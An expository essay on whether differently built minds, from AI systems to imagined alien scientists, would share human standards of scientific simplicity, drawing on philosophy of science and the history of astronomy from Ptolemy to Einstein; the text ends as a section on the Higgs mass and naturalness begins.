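# Would a different kind of mind share human standards of scientific simplicity?

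## What scientists mean by simplicity, and how minds could differ

Simplicity is one standard scientists use to choose between theories. When two theories account equally well for the evidence, most scientists prefer the one that assumes less. According to *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle recommended this preference, Newton included a version of it among his rules of reasoning, and the physicist Steven Weinberg wrote that he and his colleagues demand simplicity of a principle before they take it seriously. But all of these people had human senses, memories and lifespans. It is an open question whether a different kind of reasoner, perhaps a far more capable one, would prefer the same theories.

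Scientists need some standard of this sort because measurements never single out one theory. Suppose a student hangs ten different weights on a spring and measures how far it stretches each time. On a graph, the ten points lie close to a straight line, but small measurement errors keep them from lying exactly on it. A polynomial of the ninth degree (an equation with powers of the weight up to the ninth) can pass through every point exactly, and so can infinitely many polynomials of higher degree. These curves may give very different predictions for an eleventh weight. The measurements don't favour one exact fit over another, so the student needs some other basis for choosing a curve. Most students would draw the straight line, although it fits the points less well, and would give simplicity as the reason.

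The preference is common but not universal. According to *Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the editors of a volume on simplicity wrote to 25 Nobel laureates in economics, almost all replied that simplicity played a role in their research. The biologist Francis Crick thought Occam's razor (the maxim not to posit more entities than necessary) was useful in physics but dangerous in biology.

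### Four measures

A theory is simple when it assumes little, but there are several ways to measure how much it assumes. One is to count the kinds of entity it postulates, which is how most philosophers read Occam's razor. Another is to count its independent principles, the laws or assumptions that do not follow from one another. A third is to count its free parameters, the numbers that must be estimated from data. A fourth is to measure its description length, the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. This requires first choosing a reference machine, the computer whose programs serve as the descriptions. If each coefficient takes ten bits to write down, the two curves for the spring compare as follows.

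| Measure | Straight line | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of entity | springs and weights | springs and weights |
| Independent principles | one equation | one equation |
| Free parameters | 2 | 10 |
| Description length of the coefficients | 20 bits | 100 bits |

Description length can also measure simplicity and accuracy in the same unit. The straight line misses the points, so a full record of the measurements must include the size of each miss. If each miss takes three bits to record, the line and its misses take 20 + 30 = 50 bits, compared with 100 for the polynomial. If the points scatter so widely that each miss takes nine bits, the total for the line is 110 bits, and the polynomial gives the shorter record.

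The measures can also disagree. Astronomers who postulated Neptune added an unseen body to the solar system, which let them explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. This raised the number of individual bodies by one but left the number of kinds unchanged, since planets were already known. Gregor Mendel's work on peas shows a difference between counting free parameters and measuring description length. His seven experiments gave an average ratio of dominant to recessive traits of 2.98 to 1, and he proposed that the true ratio was 3 to 1. Both ratios contain one number, so the number of parameters cannot explain his choice, but "3" is shorter to write than "2.98".

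A small number of parameters can also mislead. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that a suitable equation with one adjustable parameter can trace anything from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant. They therefore distinguish parsimony by components, meaning few causes or mechanisms, from parsimony by constraints, meaning that the model could fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and simple by constraints. People who dispute which of two theories is simpler sometimes disagree about which of these things to count, and scientists' answers to that question have changed over time.

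### Elegance, and two meanings of "natural"

Scientists also call theories elegant, meaning that they explain much from few assumptions that fit well together. In doing so, scientists are partly reporting how a theory strikes them. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses "elegance" more narrowly, for the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles.) McAllister, a philosopher of science, argues that working scientists apply two criteria of simplicity, and that an account of their choices is mistaken if it conflates them. One is logico-empirical, which scientists treat as a sign of future predictive success, and the other is quasi-aesthetic.

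Survey evidence supports the idea that feeling plays a part in this. In *Beauty is truth*, a report from the think tank Theos, 40% of the scientists surveyed in India and 32% of those in the United Kingdom recalled a sense of clarity on seeing how things fit together. Physicists tended to associate beauty with symmetry and simplicity, and biologists more often with complexity, though both groups mentioned elegance. Such a difference between two human professions is a reason to be careful about attributing a single taste to science. Any mind that can read an equation, including one unlike ours, can count its parameters, but it need not feel anything when the count is low. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, observes that the aesthetic and practical appeal of simple theories is easy to see, but that how simplicity could be a guide to truth remains a puzzle.

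"Natural" has two technical senses that are easy to confuse. In metaphysics, following David Lewis, a natural property is one that marks a real similarity between things, as "green" is usually thought to do. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* illustrates this with the property of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. An electron and the handle of a spoon share the second property without resembling each other in any interesting way. This sense bears on simplicity because the number of kinds one counts depends on which groupings one accepts as kinds.

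In particle physics, a constant is natural if its value does not depend on a very precise cancellation between unrelated quantities. If a theory yields the value 1 only by subtracting 1,000,000,000,000 from 1,000,000,000,001, and gives no reason why the two large numbers should nearly match, physicists call the result unnatural, or fine-tuned. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) describes attempts to formalise this kind of naturalness as a limit on how much fine-tuning a theory may contain. A theory can exceed such a limit even if it has few parameters and a short description.

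### Inductive bias

The student's preference in the spring example is an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The cognitive scientist Griffiths (2020) writes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that machine learning researchers define the term broadly, as anything other than the data that influences the conclusion. If two learners see the same ten points and predict different values for an eleventh, the difference must come from their biases.

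A learner's preference for orderly answers can come from how it searches, without anyone having written it down as a rule. Dubova and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 were each fitted to data from a curve of degree 3. The fits of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predicted well, although the latter had far more parameters than the data could determine. Many different curves of degree 1,000 pass through the points, and the usual explanation is that the fitting procedure favours smooth ones. Counting the learner's parameters would not reveal this preference.

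No inductive bias is best in every possible world. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that all learners do no better than guessing on average if every possible way the unseen cases could turn out gets the same weight.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method is right on all three days in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one, so its average error is one half. Averaged this way, a method that expects more of the same does no better than one that always expects a change, and a preference for simple hypotheses brings no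 advantage either.

How much this should worry a scientist depends on whether all histories should be weighted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting them equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past mornings then carry no information about future ones. They reject the conclusion that all methods are equally good, but accept the weaker conclusion that any method which takes in only data must have some built-in bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that almost all of the datasets in the theorem's average are patternless and impossible to compress, while the real datasets they examined compress well. If this holds generally, some biases do better than others in the actual world, though the human one is not necessarily the best.

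### How a mind could differ from ours

Minds could differ in what they observe. A human learns from less than a million hours of experience, as Griffiths notes, whereas the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. The less data a mind has, the more it must rely on its biases. A student with only ten measurements of the spring has little choice but to assume a straight line, but ten million would be enough to reveal a slight bend. Minds with different senses would also find different regularities obvious from the start.

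Minds can also differ in architecture, meaning how they represent, store and process information, rather than in what they have observed. Vocabulary is one such difference. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, consider a diagnosis on which a patient's high temperature usually goes with low blood oxygen. The diagnosis gets credit for connecting two facts. If doctors had always recorded the single quantity "temperature minus oxygenation", the same diagnosis would get less credit for connecting facts and more for predicting them one at a time, and the total would stay the same. The new vocabulary would change part of what made the diagnosis look like a good explanation without changing its predictions.

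A mind's architecture also includes its memory and computing time. Griffiths compares two ways of solving a Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, and store the answers in a gigantic lookup table with little structure. People can't learn that table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet that people can learn. A mind that could hold the table would have much less reason to want the booklet, unless it had to teach someone else. Griffiths treats the inability to copy one brain's contents into another as a separate human limitation.

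Finally, minds could have different goals. Statisticians use several formulas for trading simplicity against fit, and two of the best known set different thresholds in the spring example. Under the Akaike Information Criterion, the ninth-degree polynomial must raise the logarithm of the likelihood (roughly, how probable the curve makes the data) by more than 8 to justify its eight extra parameters. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, the threshold is about 9.2 for ten measurements and about 27.6 for a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, some philosophers see no real conflict here, because one formula may be suited to predicting accurately and the other to finding what is probably true. On that view, two reasoners with the same data and abilities could rank the curves differently and both be right, given their goals.

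Being more capable and being built differently are separate ways a mind could differ from ours. A physicist with a thousand times the memory and unlimited patience would be more capable but would still start from human concepts and human eyesight. An animal that navigates by echoes is built differently but is no better at physics. A machine could differ from us in both ways, which makes its preferences harder to interpret. If it had no interest in our simplest theories, it might no longer need the help that simplicity gives us, or it might find something else simple.

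### Three questions and three answers

The general question therefore divides into three. Would such a mind arrive at laws that predict the same observations as ours, whatever notation it used? Would it count the same laws as simple? And would it still need simplicity as a guide? Answering yes to one does not settle the others. For example, a mind with the whole lookup table in memory could agree that the booklet is the shorter description but have no need to use it.

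One broad answer is that the world would lead different minds to similar standards of simplicity. Einstein held that experience justifies the belief that nature realises "the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". If nature is orderly in that way, any successful learner will have learned the same order, and its standards should come to resemble ours wherever ours have worked.

Others hold that standards of simplicity depend on the mind that uses them. *Natural Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a sceptical view that people project contingent human concerns onto the world when they rank some properties as more natural than others. On this view, a mind with other concerns would divide things differently and count different laws as simple, even if it predicted all the same eclipses.

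The remaining answer is that simplicity serves limited minds. *Less is More* (2025) presents the brain's limited energy and working memory as a design principle that leads to parsimony. Dubova and colleagues suggest that science done with AI may move past some of the human limits that now shape how researchers use models. The philosopher Winsberg goes further in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, using the protein-structure program AlphaFold as his example to argue that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. This answer is compatible with either of the others, since a mind could recognise the same simplicity we do and not need it.

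## Extraterrestrial scientists: would they share our arithmetic and physics?

People have often imagined extraterrestrial scientists when asking whether science depends on the mind that does it. Since no one has ever encountered such scientists, the dispute rests mostly on arguments about what any thinking creature must be like. In the 1980s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that aliens would think like us about at least some things, while the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that their science need not resemble ours at all. Both assumed that the aliens would live in the same universe as we do.

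### Why arithmetic might be universal

Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gives two arguments, and warns at the outset that both are weak. The one he calls economics is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs some way of representing them to manage them. The concept of a thing helps a creature keep track of the space around it, and the concept of a goal helps it decide how to spend its time. Minsky expects aliens to have both concepts, because both are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives.

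His other argument, sparseness, is meant to explain why alternatives are missing. He thinks that for some ideas, anything that does a similar job turns out to be either the same idea or vastly more complicated. Evolution and learning tend to try simple things first, so different creatures should come across the same few ideas early on.

Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with very small computers. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, consists of a long tape of squares and a short table of rules. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of several states. The rule for that state and that square's contents determines what the machine writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Two rules are enough for a machine to count. It moves right if the square is marked, and if the square is blank, it writes a mark and then moves right.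 If it starts at the left end of a row of three marks, it makes the row four marks long, then five, then six, and never stops.

Since the table of rules defines the machine, anyone can list all possible machines by writing out every possible table, shortest first. In one common format, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which Minsky regarded as the seed of arithmetic. A machine that counted in a similar but not identical way would appear only much further down the list, so a mind that started with the simplest machines would find ordinary counting first.

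The result is suggestive, but the set-up may have favoured it. Minsky and Bobrow decided which behaviour was interesting. A Turing machine also starts with separate squares and symbols, so perhaps we should expect the simplest thing it can build to be a longer row of symbols. Researchers have since surveyed small machines more systematically.

Minsky also tries to show that nobody can alter arithmetic slightly. Suppose we remove the number 4 and count 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and so on. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 is even, and so are 7 and 9. The sum 5 + 5 has to be 9, because 9 is now the eighth number in the sequence. Once everything is consistent again, each number from 5 up has the properties that the number one lower used to have, and we have ordinary arithmetic with different names.

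Merging two numbers does more damage. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, must be zero, so 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That is a slight overstatement, since people use one of them to tell the time (five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock), but a shepherd couldn't count sheep with it.

Minsky explains this rigidity by arguing that a few rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are far fewer small sets of rules than large sets of consequences. If we change a single consequence, such as 2 + 2 = 4, there will hardly ever be another small set of rules that produces exactly the altered set. This is in effect an argument about description length, and if it is right, different minds would find the same idea simplest whatever their tastes. Minsky admits that he can't make the argument precise,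 because whether two ideas are similar depends on what one wants to use them for.

### From counting to physics

Aliens who shared our arithmetic would share our physics only if they also divided the world into similar objects and looked for similar causes. Minsky argues that learning would be impossible without dividing the world into objects. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets, and a creature that treated them all as equally important would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't use its past experience. He also argues that a creature can't control its surroundings if it has to follow every small influence at once, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. It has to find a few features that predict the effects of its actions.

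These are good reasons to think that aliens would have some objects and some causes, but weaker reasons to think they would have ours, since there may be many workable ways to group 50 features. The evidence for sparseness concerns arithmetic alone, and Minsky only suspects that it holds for other ideas. One of his candidates is linear approximation, which treats a short stretch of a curve as a straight line. If he is right about that one, an alien student with ten measurements of a spring would probably draw a straight line too. But he also expects sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. We can't tell from his few thousand machines whether general relativity, for example, is simple enough to have no near neighbours.

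Minsky also cautions that introspection is a poor guide to which of our ideas are really simple, because many things we find easy depend on very complex machinery in the brain. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us, but some aliens might find it astonishing.

Minsky's most important concession is that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Beyond that, we may not understand what matters to them. This limits what we can infer from his arguments about a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one. Such a mind would still have finite time and memory, and Minsky hopes that its methods of accounting for them would remain a kind of universal currency. But his case for shared ideas depends on the pressure to find ideas that need little time and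 memory, and that pressure could weaken as computing power grows.

### A different inquirer, a different science

*The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (Rescher, 1987) describes our scientific picture of nature as the product of an interaction between nature and the people who investigate it, to which both contribute inseparably. Different investigators could produce a different picture of the same nature. Rescher expects alien scientists to differ from us in how they formulate their science, what they study and which concepts they use. For example, a species that lived in the dark under the ice of one of Jupiter's moons might know a great deal about currents and pressure but have no idea that stars existed.

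On this view, the two sciences would not converge over time. Rescher rejects the "one-world one-science" argument, according to which a single world allows only a single science. That argument underlies the common picture of an advanced civilisation as further along our own path, with textbooks containing what we would eventually discover ourselves. Rescher accepts that science can support claims about reality, but holds that the reality it describes is a characteristically human one.

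The trouble with this argument is that two parties can both contribute to a result without the result depending much on either. If one carpenter measures a table in inches and another in centimetres, anyone can convert one measurement into the other. Differences in viewpoint can disappear in a similar way. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, describes two groups of imaginary astronomers on Mercury's equator, a quarter of the way round the planet from each other. One group would see the Sun rise, stop and set again before it rose properly, while the other would see something quite different. They would develop very different cosmologies, and each would scoff at the other's. But a single account of Mercury's orbit and rotation explains what both groups see, so they could resolve their disagreement by comparing observations. Rescher needs differences that would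 survive such a comparison, and these are more likely to come from the inquirers' architecture or interests than from their location.

Science fiction has explored such differences. In *A philosophy of first contact*, Simons (2021) sorts novels by how their characters cope with aliens. In some, the two sides understand each other at once. In others, the humans shoot without trying to communicate, or a gifted individual makes contact by telepathy. Carl Sagan's *Contact* relies on mathematics, with a message that arrives as prime numbers and turns out to contain plans for a machine. Stanisław Lem thought that all of these stories rested on a "myth of cognitive universality". In his novel *Solaris*, scientists study an ocean that seems to be alive, and they fail because they lack both the right questions and the right answers.

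Minsky argues for something that *Contact* takes for granted. His argument doesn't support all of Sagan's plot, because, as Simons remarks, there is quite a gap between prime numbers and daily conversation. Lem's *Solaris* doesn't strongly support Rescher either. Its ocean never responds to an experiment the same way twice, and scientists of any species would presumably fail to explain a phenomenon with no repeatable pattern.

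### Is there a single path?

In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson separates two claims about the laws of physics. The first is Newton's claim that the laws which govern apples on Earth also govern the Moon and planets, and the evidence for it is very good. For example, nineteenth-century scientists worked out the second law of thermodynamics with primitive engines and flasks of gas, and it recently passed a test in a merger of black holes more than a billion light-years away. Sagan and many other physicists also claim that because the laws apply everywhere, everyone must discover them. Evidence about distant galaxies can't support that inference. We would need evidence from another scientific tradition, independent of ours, and we don't have one.

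An alien civilisation might have no scientific theories. *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an excerpt from Whiteson and Warner's 2025 book, points out that people made swords, bread and cheese for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. In a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, Whiteson imagined creatures who spend a million years flying around a black hole and learn by feel how to travel through curved space. Minsky would probably not call this intelligence, because he reserves the term for solving new problems quickly. He excludes birds because flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve.

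Even a civilisation with theories would have to meet several conditions before we could compare its theories with ours. *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* (Johnston, 2025) describes a book that extends the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of civilisations we could communicate with. The new terms are the probabilities that a civilisation does science, that we can communicate with it, that its questions mean something to us, and that we would benefit from its answers. Nobody knows the real values, but if each probability were one half, only one civilisation in sixteen would meet all four conditions.

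In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might understand even time and causality differently, which directly challenges Minsky's view that causes are indispensable. He also doubts that counting is universal. Creatures whose bodies flow into one another might not find whole numbers natural. The philosopher Penelope Maddy pointed out to him that even humans count in different ways. Where an English speaker sees seven things on a table, a Japanese speaker may see three long things and four flat ones. But this difference is in how people group things, and it doesn't change the fact that three and four make seven.

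A better example for Whiteson's purposes comes from the philosopher Hartry Field, who rewrote Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. Field instead used relations between places, such as one distance being greater than another. Whiteson himself says the result is neither beautiful nor very useful. But because it does without numbers, a mind that cared only about having as few kinds of entity as possible might prefer it to Newton's version.

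Whiteson's remarks about the senses are more relevant to elegance. People stop asking for an explanation when an answer makes sense to them, he says, and what makes sense depends on what they are used to. Physicists describe light as partly like a wave and partly like a particle because waves and particles are familiar. A creature small enough to live among quantum effects might find quantum mechanics easy. It could use our equations and still disagree with us about which parts of physics are elegant and which are strange.

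Carroll expects more agreement than this. His favourite example is a planet, which contains something like 10^50 atoms. An astronomer can predict its path around the Sun by following its centre of mass and ignoring the individual atoms. Most other ways of summarising the atoms would not give usable equations, so aliens who wanted to predict orbits would have a reason to find the same summary. Whiteson replied that the category of planets is partly a human invention, as astronomers' disagreements over the definition show. He is right, but the centre of mass works just as well for a dwarf planet or a boulder, so aliens could use the same law without sharing our category.

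Whiteson does not entirely believe his own case. He told Carroll that the book is an exercise in checking his biases, and that his hunch is that aliens would have arithmetic. He also described showing some graduate students in Irvine the plaque from the Pioneer spacecraft, which uses a hydrogen atom to define its units. After an hour, they were nowhere close to decoding it. The students already knew the physics on the plaque, so the difficulty must have been in how it was presented. If human physicists can fail to recognise their own physics in an unfamiliar format, they could easily mistake an alien version of it for something new.

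### The same theory in other terms

If aliens had a theory that looked nothing like ours but predicted everything equally well, it might still be the same theory as ours. The philosopher John Norton gives a general reason to suspect this in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), although he is discussing human science and the claim that evidence can never determine which theory is right.

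To prove that two theories make the same predictions, someone needs a manageable description of what each one predicts. Nobody can list all the predictions, so the description will almost certainly use the theory's own central concepts. A short proof must then match the concepts of one theory to those of the other. If they match completely, the two are probably a single theory in two notations. If one theory has a concept left over, that concept may well describe nothing real, because the other theory makes the same predictions without it.

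Wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, the early versions of quantum mechanics, match completely. They use different mathematics, but physicists can convert each into the other without loss. Lorentz's theory of the ether agrees with Einstein's special relativity about every observation of moving clocks and rods, but it adds a state of absolute rest that no experiment could identify. Most physicists decided that this extra state was a fiction.

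Magnus and Frost-Arnold (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call the general strategy of denying that two such theories are distinct the "identical rivals response". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, this response requires very strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning, and there is no general guarantee that anyone can find a version of a theory with the surplus removed.

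Norton's argument also applies only to theories whose equivalence someone can prove in a paper of ordinary length, and he concludes only that we "cannot preclude" their being the same. An alien theory might have concepts so unlike ours that no human could find the proof. Whiteson asks whether our physics is the only way to think about the universe or merely the only way we can imagine. Norton's argument can't settle that question, because it covers only theories we are able to compare.

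Even where the argument works, it leaves open whether aliens would share our standards of simplicity. Two formulations of one theory can differ in length and in how many things they seem to postulate, so a human and an alien could hold the same theory and disagree about which formulation was simpler. Discarding the leftover parts is also an application of Occam's razor. Norton has another reason for discarding Lorentz's state of rest, since every steady motion is an equally good candidate for it. But he accepts that no one has to discard it, and Lorentz kept defending the ether long after 1905.

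## Circular orbits and the Higgs mass: how human standards have fared

Human astronomers have left about two thousand years of records, and their idea of simplicity changed more than once. We can study those changes, whereas we have no alien astronomers to ask. Ptolemy, Kepler and Einstein all had the same kind of brain, so if they disagreed about what makes a theory simple, the structure of the human brain alone does not determine the standard. If experience sets it, a mind with a different past might have different standards, but a mind built quite differently might also come to share ours by studying the same world.

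### Ptolemy and Copernicus

Greek astronomers took from Aristotle the principle that heavenly bodies move at constant speed in circles or combinations of circles. The planets don't appear to do this. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it slows, goes backwards for some weeks and resumes its course. Claudius Ptolemy, who wrote around AD 150, explained this with two circles. The planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle travels round a large circle, the deferent, which encloses the Earth. On the inner part of the epicycle, the planet moves backwards faster than the deferent carries it forwards.

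Two circles alone don't give the right speeds, so Ptolemy placed the Earth to one side of the deferent's centre and added the equant, a point on the other side from which the epicycle's centre would appear to sweep through equal angles in equal times. The epicycle's centre therefore still moves in a circle, but its speed varies. From the fifth century to the sixteenth, natural philosophers criticised Ptolemy for giving up constant speed, according to McAllister's *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996).

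Nicolaus Copernicus's main work, published in 1543, put the Sun at the centre and set the Earth in motion. In the popular account, he needed only 34 circles, whereas Ptolemy's system had needed eighty because astronomers kept adding epicycles to it. The added epicycles are a myth. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian Gingerich (1975) recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers had used since the thirteenth century, and found a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. The three centuries of planetary positions he calculated from the tables closely matched the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful calculator of the early sixteenth century, so Stoeffler had evidently used the plain Ptolemaic system. Even McAllister's book repeats the myth, giving Ptolemy eighty-odd circles.

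The number 34 does come from Copernicus, who gave it in an early sketch of his theory. His mature system used fewer circles for some purposes and more for others, and Gingerich doubts that even Copernicus could have settled on a final total. The comparison is more precise if it covers only the circles that determine longitude, a body's position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars. Copernicus needed 18 of these circles and Ptolemy 15. Including the slow turning of the orbits of Mercury and the outer planets raises Copernicus's total to 22. His system was also no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Predictions for Mars could be wrong by about 5 degrees under either system, ten times the width of the full Moon.

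Copernicus's theory was simpler in other respects. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn points out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that it needed only one circle per planet, compared with Ptolemy's two, to explain the broad features of the motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to go backwards. In Copernicus's theory, Mars seems to go backwards because the faster Earth is overtaking it. But calculating a planet's position, Kuhn notes, took about as much work with either system. He thinks that the simplicity Copernicus offered was vital to Kepler and Galileo, although it was not the most natural kind for professional astronomers, whose job was to calculate.

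Copernicus's system also left fewer sizes undetermined. In Ptolemy's system, one could double both of Jupiter's circles without changing where Jupiter appears in the sky, so the observed positions did not determine how large its orbit was compared with the others. For Copernicus, one circle in each planet's apparent motion only reflects the Earth's orbit. That circle must be the same size for every planet, which fixes all the distances relative to the Earth's distance from the Sun. Gingerich calls this linkage a profound simplification. Norton makes a related point in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, that the planets' wobbles are synchronized and Ptolemaic astronomers could only call this a coincidence.

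Copernicus also wanted to get rid of the equant. He replaced it with extra circles that turned at constant speed, which is one reason his total is so high. Some leading astronomers admired him most for removing the equant. Erasmus Reinhold wrote on the title page of his copy that celestial motion is uniform and circular, and Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age, thought the equant far more absurd than a moving Earth. To recover constant circular motion, Copernicus gave up a stationary Earth and the accepted explanation of why stones fall, which depended on it.

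### Kepler, Newton and Einstein

Johannes Kepler gave up the circular orbit while using Tycho's observations to look for the path of Mars from 1600 to 1605. A circle was too wide at the sides by 800 or 900 units, on a scale where the average radius of the orbit was 152,350, an error of little more than half a percent. An oval was too narrow by about 400 units. An ellipse lay between the two, and in 1609 Kepler published the law that every planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

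Whether Kepler's ellipses were simpler than Copernicus's circles depends on what one counts. As McAllister notes, a circle takes one number to describe (its radius) and an ellipse takes two (the lengths of its axes), but Kepler needed fewer ellipses than Copernicus needed circles. Most of Kepler's contemporaries disliked the ellipse and thought of it as a distorted circle, whereas we think of a circle as an ellipse with equal axes. In 1607 the astronomer David Fabricius told Kepler that the ellipse was absurd and urged him to keep a perfect circle and add "another little epicycle". Galileo knew Kepler's work but still wrote in 1632 that only circular motion suited the heavenly bodies.

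Accurate predictions eventually won astronomers over to Kepler's elliptical orbits. In 1624 Peter Crüger, a professor of mathematics in Danzig, wrote that he rejected Kepler's hypotheses and trusted God to provide another theory of Mars. In 1627 Kepler published the Rudolphine Tables, which let astronomers check his laws against observations. By 1629 Crüger was studying the foundations of the tables, and he wrote that the elliptical orbits no longer repelled him.

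Isaac Newton looked for simplicity in the law behind the motion rather than in the shape of the path. In his theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them, and this one law explains both planetary orbits and falling stones. But the planets also pull on one another, so no orbit is exactly an ellipse, and Newton's followers had to give up simple shapes. They also gave up the demand that bodies act on each other only by contact.

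Leibniz wanted to unify physics differently, through general principles such as the conservation of force. McAllister sees no objective basis for saying which approach unified more. Physicists mostly followed Newton's approach for two centuries, then moved towards principles more like Leibniz's.

Mercury did not quite fit Newton's law. Its orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century, an amount that would take more than eight thousand years to add up to one degree. Astronomers first searched for an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, the method that had worked with Neptune, but there was none. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This gives the right answer for Mercury by adding digits to the exponent rather than a new kind of entity.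 But it goes against the preference for whole-number exponents, which McAllister lists among the forms of simplicity that physicists have defended, and it later failed for the Moon.

Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, yields the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment. It replaces Newton's force with curved space and time, and his single equation with ten linked ones that are much harder to solve, so it is less simple than Newton's theory if simplicity means ease of calculation. Einstein cared more about having few independent principles, including the principle that the laws take the same form for every observer. He thought that small effects such as the bending of light mattered less than the "great simplification of the theoretical basis of physics as a whole". Even his ally Max Planck disagreed with him about what was basic, and in 1914 they argued over whether the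 simplest physics starts from accelerated or unaccelerated motion.

McAllister distinguishes the form of simplicity that scientists value from how much of it they want. Throughout this history, nearly all scientists have wanted more of whichever form they valued. The physicist Paul Dirac was one of the few exceptions. He favoured a theory that included magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that known principles allowed but did not require, because he would have been surprised if nature had made no use of them. The history of astronomy therefore gives good evidence that human architecture does not fix which form of simplicity scientists value, but little evidence that a successful science could do without some preference for simplicity.

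### How success shapes taste

McAllister explains the changes in form with what he calls the aesthetic induction. Scientists first judge theories by empirical criteria, such as agreement with the data and successful new predictions. They then learn, mostly unconsciously, which other features the successful theories had in common, and come to find those features beautiful. In his model, a community weights each feature in proportion to the success of the current and recent theories that have it.

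These weights change slowly because each depends on the record of a whole group of theories. In a simplified model, astronomers weight circular motion by the fraction of circle-based theories that have worked. If 40 out of 50 have worked, the weight is 0.80. If the next five all fail, it falls only to about 0.73, so astronomers can go on admiring circles even after a theory with ellipses has done better.

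McAllister thinks something like this happened in Kepler's time. Aristotelian science agreed well with everyday experience, which gave astronomers confidence in its other principles, including circular motion. They resisted the ellipse until its predictions had a good record of their own. McAllister therefore regards Copernicus as a conservative and Kepler as the revolutionary.

Montano (2013), in *Beauty in science*, argues that the aesthetic induction suffers from anomalies and inconsistencies, and offers a revised version. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, which could produce the same pattern as the aesthetic induction even if success had no direct effect on taste. The tastes would come from experience under either explanation, but historical records can hardly separate the two, because the theories that scientists meet most often are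 usually the successful ones.

A learner with a different record of successes would probably acquire different tastes, even if it had a human brain. Astronomers kept using circles for so long partly because the planets' orbits are nearly circular. In a planetary system with long, comet-like orbits, astronomers would have had little early success with circles and no reason to grow fond of them. Researchers can run a version of this experiment by training neural networks on orbits, since the networks can start without any history of astronomy.

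One reply is that living in the same world would correct such differences. Norton argues that the world limits which criteria can succeed. People who rely on entrails or horoscopes will predict badly, however much they like the method. He treats simplicity as a stand-in for background facts about a particular subject, so two learners who know the same facts about planets should come to trust the same features of planetary theories.

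McAllister is more cautious. He thinks that if some aesthetic features do correlate with success, the aesthetic induction is at least as likely as any other method to find them, given enough time. If no such features exist, scientists' tastes will keep changing. In 1996, he saw little evidence that scientists had found any.

The reply works best for tastes that affect predictions. Observations did correct the preference for circles, though only after nearly two thousand years from Aristotle's time. They can't correct a preference between two ways of organising a theory if both make the same predictions. Correction also depends on someone developing the unfashionable theory. As Kuhn observes, Copernicus's system became more accurate than Ptolemy's only after Kepler revised it, and Kepler would not have done so without other reasons for favouring it.

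### Why physicists expected new particles near the Higgs mass

Particle physicists have recently tested one of their standards, naturalness, which is the preference for constants that need no fine-tuning. The constant was the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Its mass is about 125 GeV, where one GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton.

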